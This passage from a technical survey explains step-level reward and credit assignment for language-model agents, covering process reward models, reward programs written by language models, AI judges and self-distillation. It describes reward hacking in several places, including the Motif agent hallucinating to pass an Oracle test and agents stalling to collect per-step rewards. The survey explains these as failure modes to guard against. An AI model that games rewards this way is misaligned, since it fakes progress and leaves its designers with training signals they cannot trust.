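A designer can also get step rewards from a model trained only on whole solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues attribute this approach, called implicit process rewards, to Yuan and colleagues and to Cui and colleagues. *BioPRM* (2026), a paper on checking biological protocols, notes that it depends on writing the reward in a particular form. A language model $\pi_\phi$ starts as a copy of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the score of a whole solution $y$ to problem $x$ is

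$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training makes this score high for solutions with right answers and low for the others. The probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term for each token:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

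In the ten-choice task, suppose the trained model picks the right option at the third choice 90% of the time, while the reference model picks it half of the time. The right option then earns a reward of $\beta \log 1.8$, or $+0.59\beta$, and the wrong one earns $\beta \log 0.2$, or $-1.61\beta$. If the two models agree everywhere else, the other nine choices earn zero.

Many divisions of a final score add up correctly, including one that puts everything on the last token. What rules that out here is that probabilities must add up to 1. Rearranging the formula for $r(y)$ and summing over every way of finishing a partial solution $y_{\le t}$ gives

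$$\sum_{i \le t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

The rewards so far therefore add up to a kind of average of the final scores that the reference model would reach from that point, with extra weight on high scores. Each token's reward is the change in this average, so an opening that leads to better solutions than another gets a higher total reward. This identity holds whatever the model has learned, but the rewards are useful only if $r(y)$ is accurate for solutions outside the training data, which covers just a few of the possible solutions to each problem.

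Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, applies the idea online by continuing to train $\pi_\phi$ during reinforcement learning on the policy's latest solutions, labeled only by whether their answers were right. The scoring model can therefore adapt as the policy changes, unlike Math-Shepherd's, which was fixed.

### The case against

DeepSeek's researchers gave three reasons in 2025 for not using process reward models to train DeepSeek-R1. First, general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned step score makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates training. The researchers agreed that such models help to select among finished answers, but judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small for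 the extra computation. Setlur and colleagues had earlier reported that automatically labelled process reward models typically gain only 1 to 2% over outcome reward models, which gives this judgment some support.

Label quality is part of the problem. Alibaba's Qwen researchers reported in 2025 that models trained on sampled labels generalized worse than models trained on labels from people or AI judges. This seems to conflict with Math-Shepherd, whose sampled labels led to better selection of solutions on MATH than PRM800K's human labels. But that comparison doesn't show which source gives the better label for the same step, because PRM800K contains solutions by a different model, GPT-4, and Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times as large.

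Benchmarks of error detection test the scores more directly. ProcessBench contains solutions to problems from school level to olympiad level, each labelled with the position of its first mistake or as correct. The main measure is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. A model that finds the first mistake in 40% of flawed solutions and passes 95% of correct ones scores 56%, while a model that never reports a mistake scores zero. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the benchmark showed that existing process reward models typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

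A low score on ProcessBench indicates a serious fault in a model meant to judge correctness, but it is weaker evidence against a model that predicts the chance of success. If a policy usually corrects a certain mistake, a high predicted chance of success after that mistake is accurate, even though the benchmark counts it as a failure to detect the mistake.

### Replies and alternatives

Some scoring models, such as GenPRM (described in *PRO-Step*, 2026), write out their reasoning before they label a step. This lets GenPRM do some of the checking that instructed critics do, but it has to generate text for every score. *PRO-Step* extends the approach to answering questions with retrieved documents, where the model has to check both a step's logic and whether the documents support it.

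Some methods replace the learned score with a program where possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) specifies the input and output types of every operation and uses a program to check each step against them. This check needs no step labels and leaves no learned score to exploit. But it only checks types, so a step that should return a date passes even if it returns the wrong date.

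The paper also points out that outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether an agent's action is correct, so designers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. A web search, for example, isn't true or false the way a line of algebra is. A step score for an agent therefore usually has to estimate the chance of success or progress, which depends on the policy that continues the task.

A process reward model can serve as a secondary reward. *VeriGate* (2026) says that step scores can improve credit assignment but are problematic as the main signal, because a policy can exploit their systematic errors. Setlur and colleagues' method combines progress with the final outcome. Zhang treats process reward models as proxies for credit unless someone has compared their scores with what happens after the step. A designer can make this comparison before training by running continuations from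 a few hundred steps, then repeat it later with the newer policy to see whether the scores are still accurate.

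## Using AI models to write or assign rewards

Training a process reward model takes thousands of labelled steps. A general-purpose language model may already contain the information that an agent at a locked door needs a key, so some designers use such models to reward steps without collecting human labels.

### Writing the reward as a program

In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had a language model write the reward as code. The model receives the environment's source code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward programs. A new agent trains on each program, and a fitness function supplied by the designer scores how well each agent does the task. The best program goes back into the prompt with a summary of its results, and the model writes another batch. After a set number of rounds, the search returns the program with the highest score.

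The repetition matters because a first program may not run, and one that runs may still be a poor reward. It also takes most of the computation, since five rounds of 16 programs require 80 training runs. The method suits tasks where success is easy to measure after training but hard to reward along the way. The programs beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but the search had an advantage because it chose programs by the same measure of success that the comparison used.

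*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison of ways to get rewards from AI models. Reward programs matched the true objectives better than rewards based on how similar a state is to a description of the goal. But the programs need a useful symbolic description of the environment, such as a list of positions and speeds.

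LaRe, the method in *Latent Reward*, avoids the repeated training runs. Before training starts, a language model writes one program that outputs several factors instead of a reward. A small network then learns to compute a reward from these few factors, rather than from the raw state, using the least-squares fit from return decomposition.

The designer describes the task and what each number in the state means. The model writes several versions of the reward function and merges them. The system then runs the result on random states and returns any errors to the model until the code works. Without this check, at most 40% of the programs ran on any of four tasks.

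In one task, a simulated humanoid must stand up. Its state has 376 numbers, which the programs reduced to between five and six factors on average. The factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true reward, compared with 0.20 for the raw numbers. One program, shown in the appendix of *Latent Reward*, measures the torso's height and orientation, the stability of the humanoid's movement, the angles and speeds of its joints, and the force used.

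The orientation factor in that program can't distinguish an upright torso from an upside-down one. It adds up the absolute values of the four numbers that describe the torso's orientation and subtracts the sum from 1, so both positions score 0. The network can give this factor less weight, and the height may help to tell the two apart, but the network can't recover information that the program discards. The paper's proof that LaRe needs less data assumes that the true reward depends only on the factors.

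### How a learned reward can beat the true one

On some tasks, agents trained with LaRe earned more total true reward than agents that received the true reward at every step. No agent can beat one that has learned to maximise that total perfectly, but training on the robot tasks lasted at most 800,000 steps, and in a limited time another reward can be easier to learn from.

The researchers attribute this result to the factors capturing things the true reward leaves out, such as stability. A humanoid that moves steadily now is more likely to be standing later, so a reward for steadiness arrives before the true reward that steadiness leads to. The learned reward would then act partly as a value estimate, which is also how Christiano and colleagues explained their similar result with comparisons. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. LaRe also doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays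 the same, because it replaces the true reward with one whose sum only approximately matches the total reward of each episode it was fitted to.

### Comparing two observations

A language model can also replace the people who compare clips. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied this to NetHack, a dungeon game in which short messages describe what happens. The language model Llama 2 70B compared pairs of messages from recorded play, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices. It preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone", and had no preference between "It's solid stone" and an empty message. An agent trained only on the fitted reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself.

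The language model takes a lot of compute to run, but it makes its comparisons before training, so only the smaller reward model has to run at every step. The language model does need some knowledge of the game. FLAN-T5, an older model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. The reward is also limited to information that appears in the messages.

When the designers added this reward to one for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, the agent learned an unintended way to pass the test for finding the Oracle. It ate something that made its character hallucinate, which changes how monsters appear, and could then pass the test while next to a different monster. Neither reward had led to this behaviour on its own, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

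### Turning comparisons into a potential

Müller and Kudenko use a model's comparisons as a potential instead of a reward. Their method, VLM-PBRS, works with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The designer supplies a short description of the goal and, unlike in *Motif*, the task's own reward for success. The agent first explores without guidance while a camera records images. The vision-language model then receives random pairs of these images, describes how they differ with respect to the goal, and chooses the better one or neither. A network $r_\psi$ learns to score images from these choices, and the potential is

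$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_\psi(s))$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Final states have a potential of 0. If reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, the agent loses at most 0.9 of potential at that step, so reaching the goal always earns something. The cycle of comparing, fitting and training then repeats, and the system recalculates the shaping rewards in stored experience each time the potential changes.

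The researchers tested the method on simulated robot arms. For each task, they also had the vision-language model compare every pair of 100 images in both orders, and each image with itself, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time, because neither position is right in the 100 comparisons of an image with itself.

| Task | Correct labels | Chose the second image |
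|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | 41% |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | 56% |

The first four tasks used one model, and the last three used another. The first model had a strong bias towards the second image, but random ordering turns this bias into noise, because either image is equally likely to come second. The labels can therefore contain more information than their accuracy suggests. On the window task, the counts imply that the model was right about 90% of the time when it chose the first image. On the drawer task it was right only about a third of the time, so removing the order bias wouldn't have made those labels useful.

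Shaping sped up learning on every task compared with rewarding success alone, though only slightly for the drawer and the door. On the button task, learning was faster with shaping than with a hand-written reward. Adding the network's score directly to the task reward worked about as well as shaping for the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning to press the button, turn on the burner and flip the switch.

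The potential is safer because, by the shaping theorem, wrong labels can't change which policies are best under the task's own reward. In a separate test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model's labels with artificial ones of known accuracy. Labels that were at least 60% correct improved sample efficiency. With every label wrong, agents started slowly but still learned the task.

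The theorem guarantees nothing about how fast an agent learns, or about the policy it has if training stops early. It also doesn't correct the task's own reward. If that reward is given for a hallucinated Oracle, the best policy may still be to hallucinate, however accurate the potential is.

### Checking each step for a subgoal

A language model can also evaluate single steps. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, proposed CALM, in which the model breaks a task into subgoals and checks whether the latest step achieved one. The model receives the state before the action, the action and the state after it. The agent gets an extra reward for each subgoal the model identifies as achieved.

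They tested only the model's judgements and didn't train an agent with them. The task was a small game in which the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. A person labelled 256 steps from random play, of which 171 achieved a subgoal and 85 didn't. One of the models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, gave these results when it saw the full game screen:

| Source of subgoals | Found, of 171 | False alarms, of 85 | F1 | Kappa |
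|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in the prompt | 85 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Chosen by the model | 165 | 66 | 0.82 | 0.23 |

F1 combines the share of subgoals found with the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Kappa, calculated here from the published counts, is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The two measures rank the set-ups in opposite orders. F1 is misleading here because two-thirds of the steps achieved a subgoal, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.80 but a kappa of zero.

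The false alarms would matter even more in training, where few steps achieve a subgoal. Suppose two of an episode's 100 steps do. At the rates in the table, the model would give about 76 false rewards and two correct ones if it chose its own subgoals, and three or four false rewards and one correct one if the subgoals were listed for it. Some of the false alarms may have marked reasonable subgoals that the person hadn't listed, such as walking to an object.

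CALM also calls the language model at every step, so a million steps of training take a million calls. Its reward isn't a change in potential either, so in a game that let the agent drop the key, the agent could earn the reward repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again.

### Looking back over the episode

The method in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) judges a step by what came after it. A language model called the reflector reads the rest of the episode, including the rewards, and writes advice for that step, such as to pick up the green key before moving on. The agent is itself a language model, so the system can add the advice to its prompt and measure how the probability of each action changes. After $n$ episodes, the estimated advantage is

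$$\hat A(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{\pi'_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} + \log Z_i(s)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability of an action without advice, and $\pi'_i$ is its probability with the advice from episode $i$. The scale is $\beta$, and $\log Z_i$ is a constant that makes the advantages in each state average zero. In the ten-choice task, suppose the advice raises the probability of the right option at the third choice from 0.5 to 0.8. The right option then gets an advantage of $+0.69\beta$ and the wrong one gets $-0.69\beta$.

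The paper proves that for any two such sets of probabilities, there is a reward function for which this formula gives the correct advantage. The theorem also holds for bad advice, which corresponds to a different reward function. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the advantages fit the actual task.

In one experiment, an agent in a corridor had to fetch a key from one end and open a door at the other. The method estimated the known true advantages about as accurately from 10 episodes as ordinary Monte Carlo sampling did from 1,000. *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2025), an earlier thesis on the method, shows which steps the method marked as critical. A language model asked to name the critical steps identified picking up the key, and the method also identified some of the steps towards the key.

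RICOL, the full training method, repeatedly moves the policy part of the way towards the action probabilities it produces when given advice. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. PPO with a language model of the same size needed about 20,000 environment steps on most tasks. RICOL needed about a tenth as many, and about a fiftieth as many as PPO with a small network trained from scratch. The trained model outperformed the reflector, GPT-4o mini, which succeeded in at most 40% of attempts when it played the tasks itself. This may be because recognising a mistake afterwards is easier than avoiding it.

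These figures count environment steps and exclude the language models' computation. The reflector writes advice for every step, and the agent has to calculate the probability of every possible action with and without that advice. The method therefore suits tasks where there are few possible actions and trying them takes a lot of time or resources. The comparison with PPO also used a different base model, and the last stage of RICOL's training used the real rewards instead of the reflector's advice.

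A second comparison gives more direct evidence that crediting individual steps helps. When the researchers gave every step the reward of its whole episode, training was competitive only on the task where the untrained model already succeeded 25% of the time. RICOL also tolerated errors in its feedback, still learning one task when artificial feedback only marked actions as right or wrong and 70% of the marks were correct. Those errors were random, though, and a real reflector may make the same mistake every time, which more episodes won't average out.

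### Judging the turns of a language agent

When an AI judge scores each turn of an agent that browses or edits code, the designer has to decide what the judge sees, and more context doesn't always help. In CALM's tests with listed subgoals, the smallest model found none of the 171 subgoals when shown the full game screen. When shown only the area around the agent, it found 131, but also raised 42 false alarms.

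Showing the judge the outcome can help it detect an error that only mattered later, but can also mislead it. In the ten-choice task, one attempt in ten fails even after the right third choice, and a judge shown the failure may score that choice as bad. A judge that marks every turn of a failed attempt as bad and every turn of a successful one as good adds nothing to the outcome reward. A designer can hide the outcome from the judge or, as RICOL does, average the scores for the same decision over several attempts.

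A rubric should define what the score measures. If a coding agent opens a file that seems relevant but turns out not to be, a judge scoring the quality of decisions might reward the turn, while one scoring progress might give it zero. Without a rubric, a judge may switch between these criteria.

Giving the judge model a reference answer makes some turns easier to check, such as one that reports a date. The reference is less useful for deciding whether a search was sensible. It may also lead the judge to penalise a valid approach that differs from the reference, or to penalise the agent for not already having the answer.

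Asking the judge several times reduces random errors. If each vote is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Averaging the votes preserves more information than taking the majority. A turn with three favourable votes out of five earns 0.6 from the average, but 1 from the majority, the same as a turn with five. But votes from one model with one prompt often share errors. Five votes from the model that chose the second image 93% of the time would mostly repeat its bias. Swapping the order of the options between votes, or using different models, would use the same number of calls better.

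### Checking a judge before training

The first check compares the judge's labels with human labels on turns drawn at random from the agent's own attempts. A sample with an artificially high share of good turns will understate the harm done by false alarms. At least two people should label the same turns, because their agreement shows how clear the question is. For Zhang's survey, two researchers independently answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 42 papers. They agreed on 88.5% of the answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.54 to 0.91 across the questions. A judge that agrees with one person 85% of the time may therefore be nearly as good as a second person, or little better than guessing, depending on how often the answer is "yes".

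Human labels aren't enough to establish whether a turn helped, because people may make the same mistakes as the judge. As with a process reward model, the designer should also compare the judge's scores with the change in success rate between continuations started just before each turn and those started just after it.

With too few continuations, this comparison underestimates the judge's accuracy. Suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 across turns, and the agent succeeds about half of the time. With 20 continuations from each point, noise would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.78. With 80, the limit would rise to about 0.93. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 using 20 continuations is therefore more accurate than that figure suggests.

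The designer should also check the highest-scoring turns separately, since training will make similar turns more common. A judge can rank ordinary turns well but overrate a few unusual ones, and an agent may learn to exploit these errors, as happened in the video-editing experiment.

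## Scoring every token with a better-informed teacher

An AI judge has to produce a verdict for every step it scores. A language model can also score text without giving a verdict, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On-policy distillation turns those probabilities into step rewards. A student model writes an answer to a question $x$. A teacher model, usually a larger or better-trained one, then reads the same text and gives its own probability for each token $y_t$ that the student wrote. The token's score is

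$$d_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the score is log 3, or +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives 0.05 and the student gives 0.5, the score is −2.3. If both give the token the same probability, the score is zero.

"On-policy" means the student trains on its own text. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, so it never practises recovering from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make.

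*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows a teacher's scores for each token of a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

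Thinking Machines set the discount to zero, so each score affects only its own token, because counting later scores had not improved results in practice. This one-step horizon works only if the teacher's next-token probabilities already reflect what is likely to follow. The teacher therefore serves the same purpose as the heuristic in Cheng and colleagues' method.

### What the computing savings depend on

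A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is. A teacher scores every token, so its scores can carry more information as the answer gets longer. Thinking Machines tested how much computation this scoring saves.

One test started from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates. The post estimates that training on more teacher-written answers would have taken 9 times as much computation if those answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. Both figures are extrapolations, because nobody ran the longer training. The post also cites the Qwen3 developers, who reported 74.4% on the same benchmark after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of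 reinforcement learning.

The most direct comparison with reinforcement learning used a single base model. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level with 7 to 10 times fewer updates and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 times less computation. Computation fell by more than the number of updates because the copy also trained on shorter texts and smaller batches. The teacher existed only because the reinforcement learning had already been done, so the experiment measures how fast a student can copy a strategy and excludes the computation needed to find it. Thinking Machines similarly argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on search.

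A developer that already has good teachers can therefore get these savings. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers. But a developer trying to improve its strongest model has no better model to copy.

### The same model with a hint

Self-distillation avoids this by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes extra information, such as the answer, an error message or a critique. The teacher only recalculates the probabilities of the student's tokens, which is much faster than generating text.

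Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The hint can include the output of a failed program or a successful attempt from the same group. In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the model lowers the probability of the code that sets the end of the range and barely changes the probabilities of most other tokens. SDPO also scores tokens the student could have written but didn't, up to the 100 most likely at each position.

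On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only hints were successful attempts, SDPO averaged about 70% after five hours of training and GRPO about 67%. GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons behind these averages, and one comparison, chemistry questions with Olmo3, accounts for about 70% of the total gain.

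SDPO uses more information than GRPO and gives each token its own credit. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's scores over each answer and gave every token that average. This sequence-level version has credit as coarse as GRPO's, yet it clearly beat GRPO. Scoring each token separately did better, and scoring many possible tokens at each position did best. So finer credit helped, but part of SDPO's advantage came from hints that contain more than a pass or fail. Results also varied with the hint, and after 60 updates students reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only program output, 42.6% when it saw only successful attempts, and 48.3% when it saw both.

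The method needs a model that can use a hint. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mixing in GRPO's advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed a similar method, OPSD, for mathematics. Their teacher sees a full reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems:

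| Model size | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, after 100 updates | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD was clearly better for the smallest model. For the other two, the ranking depends on whether OPSD is judged by its best checkpoint or its last. OPSD did generate far less text, with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The training problems were also a poor fit for GRPO, because within 100 updates, more than half of its batches contained only groups whose attempts all had the same result.

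Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student disagreed far more about some stylistic words, such as those that connect one thought to the next, than about numbers and mathematical terms. These words dominated the training signal. Capping each token's contribution kept the smallest model's accuracy from collapsing.

### When a hint changes the wording

Style words illustrate a general objection to the score. It measures how a hint changes the model's prediction of a token, but credit should measure how the token changes the chance of success. If the hinted model chose each token exactly as often as successful attempts do, the score would be the logarithm of the hindsight ratio and would rank tokens correctly, but putting a hint in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will choose tokens this way.

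Suppose a student writes "So" half the time and "Therefore" the other half, and both lead to the right answer equally often. The reference solution uses "Therefore", so the hinted model gives it a probability of 0.8. "Therefore" then scores +0.47 and "So" scores −0.92, though the choice of word doesn't affect the result.

The score can also penalize tokens that help. A student that is uncertain of its result may write "Wait" and check its work. The same model may be less likely to do this when its prompt contains the answer. If the probability of "Wait" falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the token scores −1.6, and training discourages the checking that the student needs when it doesn't have the answer.

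Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, work out what the scores add up to. They assume that the model's predictions with and without the feedback $z$ are consistent with a single joint distribution $P$ over answers and feedback. The scores for an answer $y$ then sum to

$$\sum_t d_t = \log \frac{P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)}$$

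An answer therefore scores well if it makes the feedback more likely. This is what a designer wants when the feedback is "passed", but other feedback can give odd results. A line of code that divides by zero makes a report of division by zero more likely, so the formula would reward the bug if it used the true probabilities. SDPO depends on the model treating the report as a warning.

In one of Shen and colleagues' programming examples, the word "import" and a stock opening phrase scored as high as the choice of algorithm. To correct for this, they also give the teacher a different problem with the same answer and feedback. A token that remains likely with the different problem is probably generic, so they subtract a tenth of its log probability in that setting from its score. They report better overall results than SDPO on two models, most clearly on the weaker one.

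A hint can also leak the answer into the teacher's predictions. If the teacher's prompt contains the answer 42, the teacher may expect "42" before the working supports it. The student can't see the answer, so it can copy this prediction only by memorizing that the question goes with 42. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as rapid early gains followed by a gradual decline. Its remedy is to train the student towards a mixture of the two models' predictions, with less weight on the teacher where they disagree more. On four science subjects, the trained model kept more variety in its answers than one trained with SDPO and did better on a test from outside the training data. The drawback is that the teacher also gets less weight when the disagreement comes from a student mistake it could correct.

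### Checking the score before relying on it

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, a Salesforce study by Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026). They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2025. For each attempt, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token's score was its log probability given the helpful explanation minus its log probability given the wrong one. They checked whether this score tracks success, whether the feedback was written from the attempt it scores, and what the training algorithm does with the score.

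To test the token scores, the researchers averaged them over each attempt and compared correct attempts with incorrect ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5. The test makes sense because a language model's exact advantages add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start, so their total is at least zero for a correct attempt and at most zero for an incorrect one.

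The AUC was 0.505, and after adjusting for length it was 0.474, slightly worse than chance. The explanations did contain useful information, since a separate AI judge with the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, but the token probabilities did not reflect that information.

Nguyen and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the individual token scores must also be wrong. The scores could rank the options correctly at every point but exaggerate some differences and shrink others, which would distort the average. A good AUC doesn't prove that the token scores are right either, since tokens can predict success without causing it.

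The source of the feedback matters because a critique resembles the attempt it was written for. If the feedback only repeated what the model did, every attempt would match its own feedback perfectly and the score would not measure quality. To remove this effect, the researchers scored each attempt with feedback written for a different attempt at the same problem. The AUC was 0.588 with an attempt's own feedback, and 0.512 and 0.416 with two kinds of feedback from other attempts. The last figure rose to 0.587 when they compared only attempts at the same problem, so the score had no stable relation with success. A similar question arises for SDPO, because it gives the teacher a successful attempt as its own reference solution.

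The training algorithm can also distort a score before using it. It may subtract an average, which can turn a positive score negative, or limit extreme values. In one analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain received 57% to 71% of the total credit, counting positive and negative credit alike.

The researchers then trained the model with five combinations of the token score and the usual outcome advantage. These scored 24.2% to 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with the outcome advantage alone. Since all five kept the outcome advantage, adding the token scores is what lowered accuracy. Unfinished answers don't explain the gap, because all five versions produced complete answers more often than GRPO. The reported uncertainty covers variation between problems, not between training runs, but a gap of 30 points or more is unlikely to be luck.

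In the same study, the score worked when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on biology questions, giving the teacher only the correct answer as a hint. With the model's thinking mode off, the AUC was 0.924, and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. With thinking mode on, the AUC was 0.813, and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. However, this part of the study had no GRPO baseline, and biology was the only subject where Hübotter and colleagues found GRPO ahead of SDPO after five hours with both of their models.

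The two cases fit the idea that a score should separate good attempts from bad ones before a designer trains on it. But they differ in model, subject, type of hint and training method, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The AUC check is still worth running because it needs only some finished attempts with known results and one pass of the teacher over each.

### Letting the outcome set the direction

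Some methods use the teacher only to set the size of each token's credit. The outcome still determines the sign, so every token gets positive credit if the attempt succeeds and negative credit if it fails.

In Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, the teacher sees the correct answer. The method scales its disagreement with the student to a number $k_t$ between 0 and 1 for each token, and the weight on GRPO's advantage $A$ is

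$$w_t = 0.5 + (0.5 - k_t)\,\text{sign}(A)$$

A token with a disagreement of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1 in a successful attempt and 0.9 in a failed one, before a final rescaling. Disagreement often jumps at words such as "So" or "But", where the reasoning changes direction, then falls even if the new direction is wrong. GEAR therefore applies the weight at the jump to all later tokens until the student's uncertainty rises sharply again. The paper reports that GEAR outperformed GRPO on eight math and tool-use benchmarks, by up to about 20% where GRPO did poorly.

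*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) assigns weights to whole turns. The teacher sees a short description of useful skills for the task, and the method adds up the token scores within each turn. It uses these totals to update an estimate of the probability $p$ that the attempt will succeed. The estimate starts at the group's success rate, and the method adds each turn's total to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose half of the group succeeds and three turns in a row each score +1. If earlier totals aren't discounted, the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Each turn is credited with the increase it produces, here 0.23, 0.15 and 0.07, so the same score counts for less once success looks likely. The method then uses these credits to raise or lower each turn's share of GRPO's advantage within fixed limits.

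The table gives success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks. StepOPSD also works with turns but scores each one separately:

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| OPSD alone | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| GRPO with OPSD | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| StepOPSD | 73.4% | 88.4% |
| AgentOPSD | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The agent learned little from the teacher's scores without the outcome reward. Adding the scores to that reward improved results by 8 to 9 points with AgentOPSD. Keeping a running estimate improved greatly on StepOPSD for the smaller model, but by only 0.7 points for the larger one. Updating the estimate after every token instead of every turn lowered the larger model's result to 85.9%.

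Keeping the sign of the outcome doesn't stop the agent from learning a teacher's irrelevant preferences. Suppose GEAR's teacher prefers option A at the irrelevant second choice in the ten-choice task, with a disagreement of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Before rescaling, A gets +0.5 × 0.9 after a success and −0.5 × 0.1 after a failure. Half of the attempts succeed, so A's credit averages +0.2, and by the same calculation B's averages −0.2. The agent learns to prefer A, even though every update had the sign of the outcome. Rescaling changes the size of this bias but doesn't remove it. AgentOPSD's weights can cause the same problem, because they also give more credit to the teacher's preferred choices after a success and more blame to other choices after a failure.

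These methods also lose one benefit of self-distillation. When every attempt in a group fails, they learn nothing, because every advantage is zero and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero. SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

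## How step rewards are exploited and how to limit it

Suppose an AI judge gives an agent a reward of 0.1 for every step that looks plausible, and the task itself gives 1 for success. An agent that takes ten good steps and then succeeds 90% of the time receives 1.9 on average, 1.0 from the judge and 0.9 from the task. An agent that takes 50 plausible-looking steps and never finishes receives 5. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes, because all 50 steps may be plausible. A larger reward for success helps only if the designer also limits the number of steps. With a limit of 50 steps, the reward for success would have to exceed about 4.4 to make finishing better than stalling, and with a limit of 200 it would have to exceed about 21.

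An agent often stalls in this way by repeating a behavior, which increases its total reward whenever it can collect the same reward twice. The policy Setlur and colleagues describe did this by rephrasing the question, and the bicycle agent by riding in circles.

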